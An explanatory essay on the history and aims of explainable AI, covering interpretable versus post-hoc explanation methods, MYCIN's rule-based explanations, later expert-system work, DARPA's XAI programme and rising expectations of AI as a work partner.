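# Explainable AI: why the field arose, and the case for AI co-workers that people can understand

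## What is explainable AI, and who needs the explanations?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make the behaviour of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. The name also covers systems built for this purpose. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes an explanation as showing why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. People need explanations wherever a program's output has consequences for somebody. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common scheme for describing explanation methods, begins with a loan applicant whom an automated credit-scoring system turns down and a patient for whom a clinical model predicts a high risk of disease. These people want to know the reason, whether the decision was fair, and what they could change to get a different one.

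### Written rules and learned models

Whether anyone can answer these questions depends largely on how the engineers built the system. They can write the decision rules by hand, as in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. A rule-based program for loans might contain the line "if the applicant has missed more than one payment, refuse". A person can find out why such a program refused an application by looking up which rules applied.

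In machine learning, engineers collect past cases instead of writing such rules. For example, they might use several thousand old loans with a record of who repaid. They choose a general form of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure changes these numbers little by little until the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The finished formula is the model. How much a missed payment counts is therefore worked out from the data rather than chosen by an engineer. Whether a person can follow the model depends on its form and size.

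### A loan decision that a person can read

Take a very small model with two inputs, the applicant's income (in tens of thousands of dollars a year) and the number of missed payments:

score = 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2

The bank lends if the score is at least 0.5. An applicant with an income of 3 and two missed payments scores 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the bank refuses. The reason is visible in the sum, where the missed payments took away 1.6 points and the income added only 1.5.

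The applicant may also ask why the answer was not yes. With one missed payment instead of two, the score would have been 0.9 and the bank would have lent the money. An income of 3.8 with two missed payments would also have led to a yes, since it gives a score of exactly 0.5. Both answers are true, and the formula does not determine which one the bank should give. Researchers call these counterfactual explanations because each names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output.

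The explanations so far each concern one decision and are called "local". A "global" explanation covers the whole model, and here it is short. For every applicant, each missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 points, and an extra 16,000 dollars of yearly income makes up for it.

Lenders do use models of roughly this type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability.

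Even so, the applicant learns only about the model. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The weight of 0.8 reflects a pattern in old loans. A missed payment may stand in for something else, such as unstable work, so the weight doesn't prove that missing a payment causes anyone to default later.

### Why a large network offers no such reading

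A neural network, the type of model behind most current AI, also computes weighted sums, but it does so in layers. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of the inputs and applies a simple non-linear step to each, such as replacing negative results with zero. The next layer does the same with those results, and so on until the last layer, which produces a single number, the score. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters.

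Anyone with access to the network can print out all its numbers, and each step is school arithmetic, but no single number is the weight of a missed payment. The missed payments enter every sum in the first layer, their effect spreads through all the later layers, and the non-linear steps make that effect depend on the rest of the application. One more missed payment might lower this applicant's score by 0.8 points, lower a neighbour's by 0.1, and make no difference to somebody with a long credit history. A complete explanation would be the entire calculation, which no person can hold in mind. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) contrasts neural networks with expert systems, because the activity of artificial neurons yields no readable trace of reasoning.

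An opaque model, or black box, is one whose workings a person cannot follow even with access to all its numbers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also uses "black box" for a model that its owner keeps secret. Disclosure would solve the problem for a simple scoring formula that had been kept secret, but a large network would still be too complex to follow.

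How readable a model is depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person, given the inputs and parameters, could work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear formula with thousands of terms fails this test, as does an unwieldy list of rules, and a compact neural network might do better than either. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends partly on what the observer already knows.

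### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

Engineers who want an understandable system can use an interpretable model instead of an opaque one. An interpretable model is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly, so it needs no separate explanation. Rudin describes such models as constrained in form. For example, a model might be limited to a few inputs, or built so that a credit score never rises when missed payments do.

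Alternatively they keep the opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its output that a separate method produces afterwards. It may take the form of similar past cases, a highlighted region of an image or a sentence of text. A widely used variety is the local surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the opaque model in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method of this type under the name LIME. Adapted to the refused applicant, it runs as follows:

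1. Invent a large number of applicants who resemble the real one, with somewhat higher or lower incomes and a missed payment more or fewer.
2. Put each of them through the network and record the score. This requires no access to the network's inner workings.
3. Give each invented applicant a weight, large for those close to the real applicant and small for those far away.
4. Fit a formula with few terms to the recorded scores, so that its errors are smallest where the weights are largest.

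Let f(z) be the network's score for an invented applicant z, g(z) the simple formula's score, and π(z) the weight given to that applicant. The method looks for the g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with a limit on the number of terms in g. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues create the variations by deleting words, so each term left in g shows how much one word adds to or subtracts from the formula's score. For images, they grey out patches.

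Suppose the fit for this applicant comes out as 0.5 × income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.2. This is the same formula as before, and the applicant can read the same reason and the same contrast from it. Earlier, though, the formula was the model that made the decision, whereas now it approximates how the network's score changes near this applicant. A new fit for somebody with an income of 12 and no missed payments could give quite different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a good local fit implies nothing about the model as a whole, and that there may be no faithful linear formula to find if the score curves sharply even close to the applicant's case.

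Rudin makes a more fundamental objection, that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. Even when the surrogate gives the right scores, it can do so by using a different input that is correlated with the one the model uses. Martens and colleagues give a credit example in which the explanation cites "employment stability", which the model never used. An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the output. This one would only be plausible, and the applicant could not tell that it was unfaithful.

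Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and disputes that accuracy must suffer, at least where the data are tables of meaningful quantities such as loan records. The argument seems strong for loan scores, but it does not apply to every system. In *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but acknowledge that language models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

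### Two words without agreed definitions

Many writers use "interpretable" only for models that a person can follow directly and "explainable" for opaque models with an explanation attached, but this usage is far from general. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms, from "transparency" and "intelligibility" to "sensemaking", that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them. In 2016 Lipton found that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and ten years later Zhong still finds rival positions. Some researchers hold that interpretable models are explainable by default because their workings are transparent. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable but that an interpretable model need not yield a valid explanation. Survey articles tend to use the two words as synonyms.

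Practitioners are similarly divided. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study with people from industry and academia, 7 of 15 participants regarded the two terms as interchangeable, while 10 took interpretability to mean understanding the model's internals. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. The classification is approximate, since it agreed with the researchers' own answers in 88% of a sample of just 25, but even with an error of that size, most of the papers would lack such a definition.

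### Who asks for explanations

Preece and colleagues attribute the confusion over terms to the variety of people who use them. They distinguish developers, who want to test and repair a system; theorists, who want to understand how networks work; ethicists, a broad group that includes lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, who want assurance of fairness and accountability; and users, who have to decide whether to act on an output and may have to justify the action. Developers and theorists mostly ask whether engineers built the system correctly, so they need to see how it works internally. Users and ethicists care more about whether the system does the right thing, and a post-hoc explanation may be enough for them, provided that somebody tells them it is an approximation. Preece and colleagues admit that they risk overgeneralising, and observe that users, whose dissatisfaction could cause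 the technology to fail, contribute almost nothing to the literature.

Their earlier work sorted people by role in relation to a single system, and the loan example includes most of these roles. The bank's data scientists create the model, a loan officer acts on its score, the applicant is subject to the decision, former borrowers supplied the training data, perhaps without knowing it, and an auditor examines the whole system. The table lists the main audiences, including work partners, who share a task with an AI system over time. Neither Preece and colleagues nor the interview study below treats work partners as a separate group.

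| Audience | Typical question | Useful kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Why does the model get these cases wrong? | Technical detail, and a way to change inputs and watch the outputs |
| Operators | Can I rely on this score, and can I defend it? | Reasons for the single case, with the model's known limits |
| People affected | Was this fair, and what would have changed it? | A reason and a contrast in everyday words |
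| Regulators and auditors | Are the decisions lawful and safe across all cases? | An account of the whole model and its data, with records of single decisions |
| Work partners | What will the system do next, and when should I step in? | A picture of its behaviour and failures that stays current |

An explanation that suits one audience can harm another. Martens and colleagues describe a bank telling an applicant that an income above 3,000 dollars would have secured the loan, which gives the applicant something to act on but reveals the bank's threshold. Some designers respond by giving each audience a separate view of the same system. IBM built a demonstration with different interfaces for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, each more detailed than the last. Preece and colleagues prefer to put everything into a single layered explanation. For a wildlife camera, the bottom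 layer would mark the parts of the image behind the label "gorilla", the next would name the features in those parts, and the top layer would show that the system does not give the same label to pictures of people.

Most of these matches between audience and explanation are researchers' guesses. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them in military or intelligence work. The interviews only partly supported the categories. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Many were more curious about the data behind a system than about its inner workings. They wanted to try unusual cases themselves and talk to the engineers.

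Not everyone wanted an explanation, either. According to the article's abstract, about half always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The results section counts three people who explicitly asked how the AI works and several who did not care. These figures are hard to reconcile, and they all come from experienced professionals, so they are weak evidence of what someone refused a loan would want.

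One participant, who worked on human-machine teaming and had experience with drone control, described a problem much like one a work partner would face. The operator sometimes knew that the system was about to act but not how, and had to predict what it would do because they would have no chance to influence the action.

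## Why were early AI systems built to explain themselves?

Programs that could explain their output appeared about forty years before the present field of explainable AI. The best known is MYCIN, an expert system that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN used if-then rules taken from specialists to work out which organisms were likely and recommend drugs that would work against them.

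### A consultation with MYCIN

Under Rule 009, a typical rule, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative and round. The gram stain is a laboratory dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly the conclusion holds if the conditions are definitely true.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal to the facts it needed. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, show part of a consultation in which the goal is to identify an organism from a patient's blood:

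1. The program looks up the rules that can conclude something about the organism's identity. Rule 009 does not apply, since this organism is rod-shaped. Rule 003 might, but it requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a new goal.
2. Rule 037 can supply the category. Three of its conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, is a rod, and can grow with or without oxygen.
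3. The remaining condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. No rule can establish this, so the program asks the doctor.

Instead of answering the program's question, the doctor can type WHY. The program then displays Rule 037 in English, listing the three conditions already established separately from the one still open. Under this rule, if the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. Typing WHY again displays Rule 003 and the higher goal of identifying the organism.

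The HOW command traces the reasoning in the other direction, back to the rules and answers behind a condition. A doctor who doubts the condition about oxygen can type HOW and the condition's number, and learns that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for an organism that grows with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that grows only without it. If the doctor uses HOW for the gram stain, the system replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered earlier.

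Both commands read from the history tree, a record the program kept during the consultation. It listed each goal, the rules tried for it, whether they succeeded, and any further goals they created. WHY moved up the tree, and HOW moved down it. Translating the rules into English was fairly simple because they used only 60 standard components, each with its own sentence template.

The rule on the doctor's screen was the rule that had prompted the question, so the explanation was faithful in a way that post-hoc explanations of neural networks usually are not. However, the programmers wrote their knowledge of how MYCIN selected rules directly into the explanation routines, so a later change to the selection procedure could have made those routines wrong.

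### Why the builders expected doctors to want reasons

MYCIN's explanations began as a programmer's tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by the MYCIN group, recounts that Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, to help him find errors. At the weekly project meetings, the group saw that an English version would also give doctors a partial justification for each question the program asked. The program could do no more than this when the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973. Randall Davis added WHY, HOW and the history tree over the next two years.

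The group found a better reason to continue in an essay that Gorry published in 1973. Gorry had worked at M.I.T. on a program that gave advice on acute kidney failure. It used decision analysis, which compares treatments by the probabilities and values of their outcomes. The program made good decisions, but Gorry argued that if experts were to use and improve such a program directly, it would have to show the facts and steps behind a conclusion in terms a physician could understand, so that experts could correct the conclusion if it was wrong.

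The MYCIN group thought that ordinary doctors needed explanations as much as experts did. A doctor is morally and legally responsible for a treatment, whoever recommended it, and so has to understand the recommendation well enough to answer for it. The group also expected explanations to build trust, since doctors who had found the program's reasoning sensible on a few test cases would be more likely to accept its conclusions on new ones. Swartout (1981) wrote in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that explanations can also help users notice when a case lies outside the narrow field an expert system covers.

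For years these arguments rested on intuition. The group was convinced that doctors rejected purely statistical programs largely for lack of explanations, but had no controlled study to prove it. In 1980 it decided to ask doctors. Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981. Of these physicians, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors. They rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from −2 to +2.

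The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with a mean score of 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. Never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45, and never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if it was very accurate.

The survey supports a weaker conclusion. It recorded what doctors said they wanted from programs most of them had never used, and it did not ask them to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Doctors may have given "never make an incorrect diagnosis" a low score only because they did not expect perfection from anybody. More than half the respondents had also chosen to attend a course on the subject, and all the others had links to Stanford. Teach and Shortliffe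 acknowledge that they cannot generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, although they see no reason to expect a very different national result.

### Good advice that nobody used

MYCIN's advice did well in a careful test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a senior fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

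Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if a judge considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable, share of 80 ratings | Cases acceptable to a majority of the judges (five or more of eight), out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
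|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists | 42.5% to 62.5%, mean 55.5% | 3 to 5 each | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 52 acceptable ratings against 50 for the best specialist. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant, but that test included the student, so it does not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Ten cases are too few to rank the top scorers. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that MYCIN was much worse than the people it was meant to assist.

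The judges saw prescriptions without reasons, so the evaluation did not measure the value of the explanations. It does show how much experts disagreed, since the judges accepted only a little over half of what the Stanford specialists prescribed. When experts don't agree on the right answer, a doctor cannot simply check whether the program was correct, and has more reason to ask how it reached its answer.

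MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, written by its builders, gives mostly practical reasons. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour when the shared research computer was busy. Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, so they had little reason to make the effort.

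The project also had its own troubles. The rules did not cover enough kinds of infection, two medical experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the rules was hard to find. The builders admit they had also lost enthusiasm for testing MYCIN in a clinic and preferred to start a new design. Work stopped in late 1978. Within five years, new antibiotics had made much of MYCIN's knowledge out of date.

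Their next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The designers first studied how information moved through the clinic. ONCOCIN replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in. It took 5 to 7 minutes to use and let doctors change the recommended treatment. Explanations had evidently not been enough to make MYCIN usable. It remained unclear whether they were necessary, because the group had never compared doctors working with and without explanations.

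### What the rules left out

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group, reports that MYCIN's explanations could do little for a student. He had built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which should have been good teaching material because they came from experts and MYCIN could already display them in English.

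One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could display this rule, but had no record of why it was right. Tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. The expert who supplied the rule could leave out this explanation because it is the same for every child and the program gives the same advice without it. But a student would need to learn it, and a doctor might need it to decide whether an exception is justified, for instance when a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work.

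Clancey calls this missing knowledge "support" and finds two further gaps. One concerns structure, the relations between medical concepts. For example, a rule about alcoholism also required the patient to be over 17. This condition was included only to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but in the displayed rule it looked like medical evidence. MYCIN's knowledge base also never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

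The other gap concerns strategy, or why a doctor considers one possibility before another. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student who saw it ask about alcoholism before steroids might therefore look for a medical reason that didn't exist. In other cases the order did have a medical purpose, as with the conditions within a rule, but whoever wrote the rule had not recorded it.

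According to Clancey, the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combined how probable an organism was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who read "0.4" could not tell whether the organism was fairly common, or rare but dangerous to overlook.

MYCIN's explanations were still faithful, because they correctly reported which rules the program had used, but they gave nobody a reason to believe those rules. Similarly, the refused loan applicant learned only about the model.

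Adding the missing reasons to the rules might have helped a program explain itself, but if it had to reason through every step, it might also have taken longer to find the answer. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or worked out a justification slowly and tentatively when asked. They did not seem to go through the causal steps when they made a diagnosis.

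Clancey also saw that explanations have no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule can lead to bone chemistry and then to the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. Clancey concluded that an explanation has to connect with something the listener already knows. To do this, he wrote a program that related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis to a general story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site and multiplies there. In this account, alcoholism matters because it lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance.

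### Recording the designer's reasons

William Swartout met the same problem at M.I.T. with a program that adjusted doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is even slightly too high. An earlier version explained itself by translating its code into English, and some of the results were baffling. When a patient had an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added the condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps were bookkeeping, and a doctor had to guess from them that the program was about to lower the dose.

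In 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. They asked how the program calculated a figure, what its terms meant, and why its advice was sensible. One asked why the dose was temporarily reduced. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer. The trials were informal and he did not analyse them statistically, but they showed that medically trained users asked for justifications.

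Swartout traced the difficulty to the way people write programs. A programmer uses medical knowledge to decide what the code should do, and the code then works without that knowledge, much as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what baking powder is for. His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the advice program and kept a record of how it did so. It started from two separate stores of knowledge:

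- The domain model contained facts, such as that a high level of calcium in the blood makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, as digitalis also does.
- The domain principles contained general methods of treatment, such as lowering the dose of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to its dangers.

XPLAIN started with a broad goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and applied the principles to the facts to derive specific instructions. One instruction was to check the patient's calcium and reduce the dose if the level was high. XPLAIN kept a record of these steps, and when a doctor asked why, an English generator used it to trace the instruction back to the fact and principle that had produced it. The justification therefore came from how the program was actually built. If a programmer had instead attached a paragraph of text to each instruction, they could later change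 the instruction and forget to update the text.

XPLAIN reproduced major portions of the digitalis program, and Swartout and colleagues developed the approach further in a project called Explainable Expert Systems. The approach required much extra work, because someone had to write down general knowledge that the finished program did not need. It also cannot be used for weights set by training, because there are no designer's reasons to record.

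### Explanation as cooperation

Even a well-justified answer could miss the point of the question. The MYCIN group collected examples of poor responses in 1979 and 1980 and found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had been said before. MYCIN treated each question as if it were the first. It also controlled the conversation, so a doctor who knew a crucial fact had to wait until the program asked for it.

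Several researchers began to treat explanation as a conversation between the program and its user. In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) judged that edited traces of a program's reasoning helped its developers find errors but had limited value for most users. He described newer work that made explanation part of a conversation. At Stanford, Curt Langlotz adapted ONCOCIN so that the doctor proposed a treatment first. The program then compared this plan with its own and explained only the differences.

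In their literature review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) credit Ford (1990) and Brézillon (1994) as among the first to argue that explanation in intelligent systems involves cooperative problem solving. On this view, a person and a program try to solve a problem together, and an explanation is good if it helps them coordinate. This standard differs from MYCIN's, which was to give the user access to as much of the system's knowledge as possible. Cooperative explanation also requires some common ground, the knowledge that both partners share and know that they share.

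### The quiet years

These ideas had little immediate effect. Mueller and colleagues place the first generation of explainable AI systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and much less work on explanation seems to have followed in the 1990s and 2000s. This was probably partly because expert systems declined. They were expensive to build and, as MYCIN had shown, quickly went out of date. Researchers increasingly turned to models learned from data. The explanation methods developed for MYCIN and XPLAIN relied on rules or design records, which neural networks did not have.

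Work on explanation continued in a few places. Some researchers searched for a set of if-then rules, or a decision tree, that gave nearly the same answers as a trained neural network. These were early global surrogate models, which approximate the whole network, whereas LIME approximates a model only near a single prediction. Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, developed short explanations such as "customers who bought this also bought". Like the MYCIN group, they wanted people to accept good advice, although a bad film does the user far less harm than a wrong antibiotic.

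The name "explainable AI" appeared in 2004, when Michael van Lent and colleagues used it for part of Full Spectrum Command, a training simulation for the US Army. The trainee commanded computer-controlled infantry soldiers, whose behaviour had become complicated enough to puzzle their commander. In the review after a mission, the trainee could select a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what he had done and why. The program drew the answers from a log it had kept during the mission, much as MYCIN had used its history tree. Thirteen years later DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a much larger programme under the same name.

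## How has machine learning raised expectations of AI?

Doctors expected MYCIN to advise them in one narrow field. Machine learning led people to expect much more. In little over a decade, they went from asking AI to label a photograph to asking it to recommend a decision, act without supervision, and complete a whole job over hours or days. As the tasks grew, users had to know more about a system before relying on it.

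DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the agency's programme, attributes the explainability problem partly to AI's success, because the learned models that replaced expert systems were more effective but harder to explain.

### Labelling photographs

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had about 60 million parameters, and they had trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Each program could make five guesses per test photograph. All five of the Toronto network's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years most researchers in computer vision were using neural networks.

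To rely on a label, a user needs to know how often the model is wrong on pictures like their own. The competition result doesn't show this, because the test photographs were of the same kind as the training photographs. In the slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), the manager of DARPA's programme, gives the example of a system that labels a picture "cat" with a probability of 0.93. If that probability is accurate, about 93 of every 100 pictures with the same score show cats, but the user doesn't know which ones don't.

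A user can check the label on a single picture by looking at it. Analysts who search a huge collection of video cannot check everything, which is why they use the software. Gunning wanted the system to add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. If the explanation was faithful, an analyst could then reject a label based on the sofa behind the animal.

### Recommending a decision

A year before the ImageNet result, IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, scored each one against many kinds of evidence, and answered only when its confidence was high enough. IBM then began selling the technology to hospitals, including to help choose cancer treatments.

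A quiz host reveals the correct answer within seconds, but a doctor may wait months to see whether a treatment has worked, and never finds out what a different one would have done. The doctor therefore needs the reasons for a system's recommendation in this case, the alternatives, and some warning of when the system is unreliable. A radiologist interviewed for *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) wanted the software to flag when the quality of a scan limited its search for bleeding, or when the scan did not match its training data. Other participants wanted to know why a system had not chosen a different answer.

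Success in the quiz was a poor predictor of success in hospitals. In 2019, the journalist Eliza Strickland reviewed IBM's medical work for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, under a headline saying that the company had "overpromised and underdelivered".

### Acting without supervision

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. This self-play was a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well, and adjusts its parameters to get more reward. The result is a policy, which determines an action for each situation.

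AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised the professional commentators, and some thought at first that it was a mistake. It turned out to be a very good move, but at the time even an expert could not tell whether the program had found something new or gone wrong. This matters little in Go, where the rules are fixed, the result is clear and a bad move injures nobody, but a drone operator would need to know before the drone acted.

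Someone who supervises such a system must be able to predict its behaviour in new situations and know how to intervene. Gunning planned to measure both by asking users what the system would do next and how they would intervene. DARPA's call gives the example of a test operator who has to understand why a new autonomous system makes its decisions in order to decide how to use it on later missions.

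In the presentation for the programme's industry day, since put online, DARPA (2025) shows Watson and AlphaGo together on a slide about the need for explainable AI. Beside them, the slide lists six questions a user might have, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" Some of them address the system as "you", as if the user were speaking to a colleague.

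### How a promise becomes a requirement

Nobody worked with Watson or AlphaGo as a colleague in 2016, so DARPA was describing a future. The sociology of expectations studies how such descriptions influence current research. The central idea of the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is that a promise about a technology has effects long before anyone knows whether it is true.

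Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. Van Lente's central claim in *Promising technology* (1993) is that promises turn into requirements. In a later article, quoted in Nerlich's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017), van Lente and colleagues add that expectations attract allies such as investors and regulators, give them roles, and help to build "mutually binding obligations".

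Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe the process as a cycle:

1. Somebody makes a promise, at first with only a vague picture of the future world.
2. The promise leads to requirements, and people identify more specific functions that the technology should have.
3. These functions define a "protected space", meaning funding and a research project in which to pursue them.
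4. The cycle repeats. The gap between the promise and the technology may become smaller, but this does not always happen.

Expectations can also collapse. Borup and Konrad call this a hype-disappointment cycle, in which expectations strengthen for a time, then more or less suddenly lose their power to motivate and coordinate people. The expectations may grow again later, in the same or a changed form. IBM's medical venture and the decline of expert systems both appear to fit this pattern.

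DARPA's call follows the first three steps closely. It opens with "dramatic success in machine learning" and continues with advances that "promise to produce autonomous systems" able to perceive, learn, decide and act on their own. DARPA expects these systems to be of limited use because they cannot explain themselves. It therefore considers explainable AI essential for users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage "artificially intelligent partners". Research teams applying for the four-year funding had to propose ways of making models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

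DARPA's call moves quickly from success to partnership. The success DARPA had in mind was largely in models that classified data or played games, and the call offers no evidence that such models would become partners. Still, the word "partner" gives the future user a role. Borup and Konrad observe that visions of a technology often contain a script for how its users will behave. In this script, the user manages a partner, whereas somebody who reads a label on a picture only has to accept or reject it. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's web page from October 2016, is more specific about the user, referring to "future warfighters" and their "machine partners".

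DARPA's requirements were much narrower than the promise. It asked for systems that could find events of interest in collections of images, video and other data, or control a simulated vehicle. According to Gunning's slides, the analyst would use the explanations to decide which items to report, and the vehicle's operator would review them after the mission to decide which tasks to delegate next time. Both uses are helpful, but neither involves a person and a machine working together on a task while it is under way.

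The promise then spread. By November 2017, Gunning's version of the slide had replaced Watson and AlphaGo with six fields of use: transportation, security, medicine, finance, law and the military. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, repeated the argument for a wider audience in 2019. The December 2019 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, covered about 400 publications and used the sentence about partners as its starting point for defining the field. They considered the sentence incomplete, partly because it left out aims such as fairness, and their own definition mentions an audience instead of partners.

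Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also counted publications, and found that interest in explaining AI models had spread through the research community only from 2017, the year DARPA's teams began work. The timing is consistent with the theory but does not show that DARPA caused the increase, because companies were adopting opaque models during the same years. The theory is also hard to refute, because almost every large research programme, including those that succeed, begins with a promise and sets requirements. It explains why DARPA wrote about partners before any existed, but we cannot use it to predict whether they would arrive.

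### Asking for anything in ordinary words

Language models made it easier to believe that AI could be a partner. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. With further training, it can answer questions and follow instructions. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model. People could now ask one system for a letter, a summary or a computer program, and point out mistakes in the next message.

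*Unlocking AI's Potential* (Buxmann and Ellenrieder, 2024) describes the expectations that followed. Industry reports estimated that generative AI, which produces new text or images, could automate 60 to 70% of daily work. Yet the share of companies using AI in their operations had changed little in two years, according to a 2023 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. The first figure is an estimate of what the technology could do, while the second counts companies that had adopted any AI, however little they used it, so a large potential is compatible with slow adoption. Neither figure shows how much work AI had taken over.

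Buxmann and Ellenrieder conclude that companies should aim for collaboration between people and AI rather than automation alone, because AI systems make errors and people cannot see how the systems reach their outputs. They note that Microsoft was already marketing its office assistant Copilot as an "everyday AI companion". Their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that explanations are not yet good enough for non-experts to understand AI systems fully.

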